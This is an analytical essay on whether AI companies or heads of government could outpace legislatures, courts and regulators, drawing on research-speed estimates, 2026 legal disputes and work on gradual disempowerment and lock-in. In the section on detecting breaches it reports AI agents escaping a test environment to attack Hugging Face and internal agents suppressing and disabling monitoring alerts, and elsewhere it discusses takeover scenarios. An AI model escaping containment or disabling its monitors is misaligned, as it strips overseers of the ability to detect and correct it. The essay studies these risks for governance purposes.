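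In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Four-fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure.) Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. In the median of those runs, AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff arrives in February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's work, so they aren't independent evidence that research has sped up.

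Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its makers use that power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in efficiency growth. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster efficiency must grow, Cotra puts that speed-up at 2 to 3 times and so the speed-up in labour at 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the labour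 estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff say that their internal models make them about 12 times faster.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. If that doubt is correct, a regulator couldn't make up the difference by hiring either, and would need the models.

All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which might suggest that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the others. METR offers two more ordinary explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration across the industry and found one in three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which are easier to train for because computers can check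 the answers automatically. The fourth measure, which gave models five attempts at writing code with no outside tools, showed no acceleration. None of this shows whether AI is getting better twice as fast at lobbying or running a supply chain, which would matter more in a contest with a government.

### How far behind everyone else is

Anyone can download and run *open-weight* models without the developer's permission. After the best closed models are released, an overseer with enough computers therefore has to wait at most until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI put this delay at four months on average since January 2026, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and slightly longer than the delay in October 2025. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026.

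The delay is longer in computer security, where an overseer might need parity most. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months, and a narrowing gap. These measurements give little sign that the delay is growing much.

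Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the delay arithmetic to real models, measuring them by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and concludes that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which fits a doubling time of 5.5 months. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would be squared, and closed models would handle tasks about three times as long.

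Mozilla also finds that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is hard to reconcile with the slight widening of the gap that Epoch AI measured, although Mozilla and Epoch AI use different metrics.

Comparisons that use released models make overseers look better off than they are, because a company's own staff may be using newer ones. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump in Anthropic's progress and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

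Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. An overseer that buys the model on the day of release is three months behind, and at Mozilla's doubling time the ratio is about 1.5. An overseer that waits another four months for an open-weight equivalent faces a ratio of about 2.4. If progress were twice as fast, the first ratio would rise to about 2.1 and the second to nearly 6. Whether an overseer is willing and allowed to buy new models could therefore matter as much as the pace of research.

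Outsiders also learn late how capable companies' models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Even with unusually good access, METR published this judgement nearly four months later. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, so legislators can't check the conclusion.

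### Revenue against regulators' budgets

Kornbluh, who campaigns for stronger AI regulation, puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs. If the centre's budget stayed flat while company revenue grew eightfold a year, the ratio of revenue to budget would double every four months. Even the centre's private counterparts have more money. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in six months. Staffing is also a problem because civil-service salaries can't compete with the wealth available at AI companies. By Kornbluh's account, Anthropic's stock-market listing left hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each.

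These figures show that one agency is falling behind, not that the state is. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, and it could multiply the centre's budget by a hundred for about $1 billion, or 0.02% of that revenue. The small budget is a political choice that Congress could reverse in a single session.

Some of the bills Kornbluh describes aim to shorten the delay. One, from Representatives Beyer and Jacobs, would have government-assigned testers check a model before its release or broad internal use. A plan commissioned by Governor Newsom of California would have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. Under either proposal, overseers would learn about a model earlier but would not get to use it for their own work.

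### Could a company overpower a nation?

The most ambitious version of step 1 is that an AI company could become stronger than the state that is supposed to regulate it. An essay on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra also writes about research speed-ups, argues that this could happen if AI greatly accelerates AI research. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but with much faster research, a few months would mean a much larger difference in capability, and the leader's AI may become vastly more powerful than its competitors'. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Only the leader's AI would then be good enough, so the public may have to rely on it for protection against the leader.

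From there the company could supply the police and the army with AI that is loyal to the company, as Forethought also feared. Or it could sell nothing, use its AI to develop advanced weapons, and come to threaten the American military directly. 80,000 Hours describes a similar scenario, in which a company overpowers a country through strategy, persuasion or a secretly built force, but considers it more speculative than a coup using military AI systems.

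A three-month lead is worth a factor of 8 in AI capability if capability doubles every month, and a factor of about 8,000 if it doubles every week. A factor of 8 would be a serious advantage in a lawsuit or a cyberattack, but it seems unlikely to defeat an army. To shorten the doubling time from Mozilla's 5.5 months to one week, progress would have to become about 24 times faster, whereas METR measured it becoming twice as fast. Progress may accelerate further. Cotra expects acceleration to compound, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to more acceleration over the next year. This evidence doesn't rule out the argument, but the argument depends mostly on acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

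Close competition among AI companies is one reason to doubt that their power is outgrowing their overseers'. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's index and that Google's was closer to the leaders than at any time since February. A government that distrusts one of these companies can buy from another and use its AI to inspect the first one's products. But the essay argues that companies only a short time apart in development may not stay close in capability. Evenly matched companies may also all be well ahead of the legislature. In that case, competition weakens each company against the others without strengthening the legislature, except where the companies compete for its business.

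Another reason is that AI could spread to more developers. 80,000 Hours suggests that an intelligence explosion might never start or might fizzle out, letting slower developers catch up. It also suggests that progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on computing power at the time of use, which more firms can afford. Theft could also spread AI. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. But that would strengthen China, and American courts could not rely on China to protect them.

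Overseers can also use AI themselves, and this reply is strongest when they can get it promptly from more than one supplier. It fails if the only adequate model belongs to the company under inspection. *Planned Obsolescence* therefore proposes a law requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Such a law would nearly eliminate the delay for overseers that can pay, and as the table shows, a short delay keeps the ratio small even if progress is very fast. Someone outside the company would have to verify compliance.

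### Capability is not yet power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that more capable AI doesn't automatically have more power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People and institutions decide what to connect AI to and what to let it do. The essay compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop capable systems from becoming very powerful, whereas many writers on AI risk try to make sure that very powerful systems have good aims.

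Their essay concerns AI systems more than the people who command them, but the distinction applies to companies too. An AI company's data centres stand on land that a state governs, draw electricity from a grid that the state regulates, and use chips that somebody else made. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, while the largest national economy earns up to a quarter. A company can't keep growing rapidly until it catches up, because a firm with a thousandth of world output that grew tenfold a year would produce all of it after three years. Growth has to slow well before then, and we can't tell from a few good years at what size that will happen.

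AI research is the weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because an AI company can adopt its own product without waiting for customers, licences or new buildings. According to an entry in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Research output doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to code, and the entry argues only that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. Slow adoption also hinders overseers. If a hospital takes years to use AI well, a court or a ministry will probably take just as long. The company would gain power over the wider economy slowly, but it could still get much better at work it does entirely in-house, such as research, legal drafting and cyber operations, while its regulator was still testing AI on a small scale.

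This suggests a narrower version of step 1 that is easier to defend. A company can outgrow the office that inspects it just by pulling ahead in the abilities that office needs for its job, even if the company remains weaker than the state. The state's much larger resources then help only if somebody decides to use them.

### What would have to hold for companies and for governments

For the premise to be true of AI companies in general, progress would have to keep accelerating, or the delay before overseers get comparable AI would have to grow. Progress has probably been accelerating since late 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. There is little evidence that the delay is growing for released models, and outsiders can't measure it for internal ones. Overseers would also have to be unable to get equivalent AI from a rival company. They can get it today, and would lose that option only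 if one developer pulled well ahead of the rest. Finally, the company would have to turn its capability into sources of power against a state, such as money, indispensability or force. There is almost no evidence so far of capability being turned into force. A particular regulator can fall behind much more easily, if the company it oversees grows quickly and the regulator's budget doesn't.

The delay formula and measurements of the gap between models are little help in judging heads of government, because a president and a legislature can buy the same model on the same day, which makes the ratio 1. The president could still gain, because the executive branch has much more work to hand to AI, more money to spend on it, and armed forces that can use it. The president's advantage depends on how quickly each branch puts AI to use, whose instructions the executive's systems follow, and whether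 they replace officials who might have refused an order. Nobody has published figures on these factors comparable to METR's on Anthropic. The premise would be true of a president if AI took over the work of such officials faster than courts and legislators gained their own means of seeing what it was doing. That could happen even if AI research stopped accelerating.

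## How overseers lose the ability to enforce limits

A regulator can fall behind the company it inspects while the state as a whole stays much stronger. Whether the state then loses its power over the company depends on how enforcement works. An overseer has to detect a breach, decide on a response, impose it and withstand retaliation, so its chance of enforcing a limit is the product of its chances at each step. With an 80% chance at every step, it succeeds 41% of the time. If it detects only one breach in ten, it can't succeed more than 10% of the time, however good it is at the other steps.

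Having several overseers helps, but less if they depend on the same source of information. If three overseers each had an independent 41% chance of enforcing a limit, at least one would succeed 79% of the time. But a legislature, a court and a regulator may all rely on the same engineers for information about a company. If the engineers report 80% of breaches, and each overseer independently succeeds in about 51% of reported cases, each still has a 41% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 71%. If AI takes over most of the engineers' work and the few who remain report only 10% of breaches, that chance falls to 9%.

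### Detecting a breach

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) cite an MIT mapping project which found that AI regulation concentrates on deployment, operation and monitoring. They argue that by the time a system is in use, design choices have already had effects that are hard to undo. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may never face regulation that begins at deployment.

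Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the most capable models inside each company be assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter. Her reason was that companies will press for any check before a release to finish quickly. With quarterly assessments, a company could still use a model for almost three months before an assessor saw it.

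A lawsuit California brought against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests what outsiders miss. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI later admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

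These are one side's allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. But even on OpenAI's own account, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI would have wanted to know about it. An executive who used obedient AI for something forbidden would probably be harder to catch, because the AI would help hide it. Company records may not help an inspector much either. The attorney general cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

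Anyone trying to check a government's use of AI can have trouble detecting violations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its model. A monitoring tool in the government version scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only if a soldier or an official told it.

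### Deciding on a response

The bills in Congress that Kornbluh describes were still proposals in late November 2026. One would ban unlimited self-improvement by AI, and another would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. A framework from Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to publish safety standards. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling about every five and a half months, it will slightly more than double in that time.

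Congress has often dealt with its slowness by delegating decisions to expert agencies. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Delegation could therefore still help the government control companies, but it would help Congress much less in controlling a president.

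Companies can also spend money to influence the decision. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could match that sum with 0.25% of its revenue. But the industry isn't united. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

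Political spending of this kind is ordinary lobbying, which oil and tobacco companies did without AI. It makes legislators more cautious but doesn't show that a capability gap has impaired their judgement. For a capability gap to be the cause, AI would have to do something money can't already buy, such as writing a different persuasive case for every legislator faster than their staff could check the claims. Legislators could use AI to check the claims, so the outcome would depend on whether they had a comparable model and trusted it.

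Legislatures can also act quickly when they already have the authority and the question is simple. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Less than three hours later, 190 members of the National Assembly voted unanimously to end it. The constitution already gave them the power to lift martial law by a vote, so they didn't need to draft a law, and they didn't have to understand a new technology to make the decision.

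### Imposing a sanction and withstanding retaliation

A sanction works only if it takes away something the principal needs. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting every user the company allegedly misled could produce an enormous sum. The state is also asking for a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could constrain the company more than a fine it can afford.

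OpenAI's board had a stronger sanction and still failed. In November 2023 it exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was on his way back. The board, which then included Toner, completed the first three steps of enforcement but could not withstand the retaliation. Employees' freedom to refuse protected Altman. A chief executive with an AI workforce would not need to win over 700 people if the AI kept following their instructions after the board appointed a replacement.

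A state is in a similar position if punishing a company would damage the state's own defence, infrastructure or income. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a mild example. After excluding Anthropic as a security risk, the Pentagon still wanted the company to supply its model for up to six months and kept negotiating a contract. In May the government defended the exclusion in court while working out how to use Anthropic's newest model against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This dependence did not prevent the sanction, but it made an immediate, complete break unattractive.

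The United States government is still far from depending on AI companies for tax revenue. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income tax provides roughly a tenth. The government could close an AI company with little effect on its budget. That would change if AI replaced a large share of paid work and the income went to a few companies instead of to workers.

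### When leaders need fewer people

The same change could weaken citizens' influence over the state. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so a government that treats them badly risks losing their money and labor. Elections give citizens a formal say, but their ability to withhold work gives rulers a reason to respect it. If AI does the work, citizens lose that leverage and may then lose their formal say too.

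Their account doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover. A ministry replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and an army automates because its rivals do. Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them. They fear that people in general will lose influence this way, possibly including leaders if those leaders come to rely on systems they don't understand. The closing-window argument assumes that the AI stays obedient, so it relies only on the part of their account in which leaders stop depending on everyone else.

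*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses oil as an analogy for the incentives AI creates. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them content than one that taxes their wages. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies, which would earn more by investing in data centres than in people. They cite Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, as evidence that this outcome isn't inevitable.

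Political scientists disagree about the analogy's starting point, that oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined the data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after many governments had taken over the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, whether rulers control a source of income other than their people's work matters more than whether the country has one.

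Human refusal matters most at moments of crisis. South Korea's legislators could vote to end martial law in 2024 only because the troops inside the parliament building didn't stop them. The commander of the special forces later testified that President Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not done so. Obedient military robots would have carried out the order, and the vote would have failed at the third step, even though the Assembly had detected the breach immediately and decided within hours.

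Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *The Intelligence Curse* offers measurements showing that governments have already begun to depend less on their citizens in this way. Tax figures suggest the opposite for now, and no army can yet do without soldiers. But the checks could weaken at different times. A president could automate surveillance or the drafting of orders long before AI provided most of the state's income, and might then need far fewer cooperative officials while still needing taxpayers.

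### Three confrontations in 2026

Three disputes in the United States test how well enforcement works today. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cyber defence partners. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its own researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to get the model withdrawn, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes.

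That demand didn't work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. When Amodei pointed out that the order meant taking the models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

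Accounts differ on who was to blame. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that Amazon's method exposed only capabilities that several weaker models also had. Anthropic nevertheless sent engineers to Washington and trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. A US official told Axios that government testers had rejected earlier fixes as inadequate. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

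The government sent Anthropic a private letter saying that it needed an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that such letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). His bureau had $122 million for enforcement. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Legal authority and a credible threat made up for this difference in resources, which counts against any simple inference from step 1 to step 2.

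But this was an easy case for the government. It didn't have to discover a hidden model, because Fable was public and Amazon reported the problem. It faced little retaliation, since the models were three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An export control also concerns foreign access, so a similar letter might not stop a company's American employees from using a model internally.

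In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished a supplier, Anthropic, for refusing to drop limits on the government's use of its AI. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to permit all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump announced the ban on federal use at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

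Anthropic went to two federal courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two statutes. On August 27 the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend that designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The more a military depends on AI, the more often a government can make this argument to a court.

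Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a complete victory for Anthropic would not limit military AI, because the courts were deciding only whether the government could punish the company. The California judge noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its supplier.

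California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took longer to act against OpenAI than the federal executive took to act against Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16 under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws are old and general, so the state didn't have to wait for a new AI statute, but it still has to persuade a court before it can force OpenAI to change anything.

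| Who acted | Against whom | Power used | Time taken | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and Commerce Department | Anthropic | Export controls | One day from Amazon's warning | Models offline for nearly three weeks, then restored with new commitments |
| President and Pentagon | Anthropic | Control over federal purchasing | Three days from ultimatum to ban | Contracts cancelled |
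| Federal court in California | Federal executive | Review under the Constitution and one statute | Five and a half months from filing | Ruled against the government |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal executive | Review under another statute | Six and a half months from filing | Designation upheld, rehearing requested |
| California attorney general | OpenAI | Consumer-protection and nuisance law | Four months from OpenAI's disclosure to lawsuit | Case pending |

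The executive branch could coerce a leading AI company within days, so company heads had not escaped the state's control in 2026. Its power also affected other companies. OpenAI's next model was on hold while Anthropic's were offline, and Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had tools to use if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models. Bove adds that Anthropic was also under pressure from its need for federal contracts and the risk that hostility from the administration could disrupt its plans to go public.

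None of this shows that a legislature or a court could restrain a president who commands AI. Congress took no part in the June decision, and its members were questioning Kessler about it in July. At the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. The courts ruled on the president's actions, but slowly and in opposite directions. The power that makes company heads easier to control also lets a president pressure a supplier that might refuse to help with an abuse. Obedient AI would add to that power, while judges would still need officials to carry out their orders.

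### Could time favour the overseer instead?

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described the opposite of a closing window in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so the host government has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has paid for the mine, it can't move it. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share or seize the mine, especially if local staff have learned to run it. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*, because the original terms go out of date as the government's position improves. In 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise copper mines in which American companies had invested heavily.

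In the earlier bargaining example, the overseer's later chance of winning, *r*, would be higher than its present chance, *p*. The overseer would have no reason to force a confrontation early, and the company would be the one worrying about whether the other side would keep its promises. Every data centre would give the government more to threaten. A state might even benefit from welcoming AI companies now and regulating them strictly later.

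Data centres fit Vernon's description in some respects. A company can't move the buildings, cooling systems or grid connection, and a replacement site may take years to build. The government can control permits, power and water throughout. But chips account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, and they become outdated within several years, while copper stays useful for much longer. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, and companies would hesitate to invest there again.

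An AI company's most valuable assets are its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and these are also the easiest to move. The company can copy them to another country far faster than anyone can move a factory, and delete them from a site it expects to lose. If it has data centres in several countries, each host government can threaten only part of its computing power. The company's home government is in a much stronger position because it also has jurisdiction over the managers, the headquarters and many of the staff. In June, the US government stopped two models worldwide without sending anyone to a data centre.

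Stephen Kobrin (1987) found that the obsolescing bargain was much less typical of manufacturing than of mining and oil. Companies in fast-changing industries kept their bargaining power because they kept bringing technology that host governments couldn't easily develop themselves. An AI company that releases a much better model every few months is in this position. A government that took over its current model would have a useful system, but would fall behind unless it also kept the researchers and supplied them with chips. The faster AI progresses, therefore, the weaker Vernon's mechanism would be, and the closing-window argument expects progress to accelerate.

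Even where the bargain shifts towards the state, the head of government may benefit rather than the legislature or the public. Andersen and Ross's finding about oil is a warning, because the harm to democracy appeared after governments had won control of the industry from foreign companies. A president who took over a country's data centres would end the threat from the companies' chief executives, but would also gain a source of income and labour that didn't depend on the consent of taxpayers, officials or soldiers.

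## Whether lost leverage can be regained

A president who controlled a country's AI and no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers would be hard to remove. Overseers have regained lost power before, but according to step 3 of the closing-window argument, they could not do so this time. This could be true for several reasons.

*Technical irreversibility* arises because nobody can recall knowledge or copied files. Once a company has published a cheaper way to train models, or thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no court order can reverse that. *Economic irreversibility* arises when a country depends on a company. The legislature can still shut the company down, but the shutdown might do more harm than the abuse it was meant to stop. *Political irreversibility* arises when AI has replaced the generals, officials and party colleagues whose desertion could have brought a ruler down.

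The closing-window argument is about leverage, so it doesn't need technical irreversibility. A regulator can use a published training method as well as a company can. For the head of a company, economic irreversibility would be enough, although it may weaken as other suppliers appear. For a head of government, the argument needs political irreversibility, because a ruler who still depends on other people can lose their support.

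The argument doesn't require the loss to be permanent either. Someone who loses any say in government at 50 and regains it at 80 has lost it for most practical purposes, and a ruler can do much in thirty years that no successor can undo. Suppose overseers have a 10% chance each year of regaining their leverage. Half of all losses would then end within seven years, and only 4% would last at least thirty. If AI cut the annual chance to 2%, more than half would last that long. AI could therefore make a loss last a generation without making recovery impossible. The weak conclusion requires only that recovery be harder than prevention would have been.

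### Barnett's ratings of what governments could reverse

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what could stop governments from carrying out a plan to restrain AI development if they came to think AI development was too dangerous. Under the plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that could undermine the ban. They would also inspect one another. People could still use existing models.

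The plan concentrates on training because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model (Barnett includes models that could help build one), governments would have to monitor small clusters too. The developer couldn't prove that it had deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

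Barnett describes fifteen developments that could defeat the plan, in four groups, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Evasion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and gains from running models for longer |
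| Dangerous models | | | Developing them; releasing them; releasing AI that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take one chip in a little over eight years, and at the higher rate in a little over two. No government could make people forget these methods. Political obstacles, by contrast, can disappear when leaders change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the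 START treaties.

Barnett gives no criteria for the ratings, so they are best read as one researcher's informed judgements. Taken at face value, they give little support to step 3. Company influence and weak enforcement are the entries closest to a principal escaping its overseers, and Barnett rates both as reversible. Algorithmic progress makes AI development harder to stop, but it could make a principal easier to check. If a university could train a model as good as the leading company's, the company's chief executive would have no monopoly on that level of capability, and the legislature could get its own model. The same discovery could therefore hinder a government that wants to halt AI and help a legislature that wants to stop one company from dominating.

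The reassuring ratings don't transfer directly to principals either. The company influence Barnett has in mind is mainly lobbying and AI-assisted propaganda, which is very different from supplying the army's AI. The paper also assumes that governments do the restraining, so it doesn't cover a president who needs to be restrained.

In Barnett's chart of how the fifteen developments interact, company influence and society's dependence on AI make each other worse, and dependence is rated as difficult to reverse. Influence that a government could curb this year might be much harder to curb once society depends on AI. An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how this could happen. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them, economic models built on one company's AI predict a collapse, and the proposal is dropped. The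 government still has all its legal powers, but using one would now do too much economic damage, or at least people who rely on the company's forecasts believe it would.

Barnett also claims that no clear signal will precede a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a future model will be able to do, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognise that point only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to act early, starting with cheap preparatory measures.

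For principals, some warning signs would be easier to see. Anyone can look up what share of tax revenue comes from AI companies, and many people would notice if a president ignored a court. It would be harder to know whether an overseer could still win a showdown. Neither side can be sure without having one, so a legislature might find out that it had waited too long only by losing.

### How long AI could keep a regime in place

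*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most extreme claim about political irreversibility. It argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work people do, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Regimes today change partly because people die and their successors want something else. A constitution can outlast the people who wrote it, but later generations can't learn from it what those people would have thought about a problem they never imagined. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, AI could let an institution store a detailed record of its founders' values, or even an AI system that reasoned as they did, and consult it whenever a new question came up. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy from degrading.

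The institution would also need staff who kept following those values. It could use AI systems that don't age, have many of them check one another, and use a stored original to restore any that drifted. Backups in many places would protect it from disasters, and AI police could prevent a rebellion. All of this requires obedient AI, as does the closing-window argument.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, later work from Forethought, notes that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. It suggests that AI could also let people make commitments they could never take back. A dictator might set up AI to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the dictator's own country, which would make foreign states more reluctant to attack. But the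 same technology could help overseers, because a company that could bind itself in this way could make the credible promises that the commitment problem otherwise rules out.

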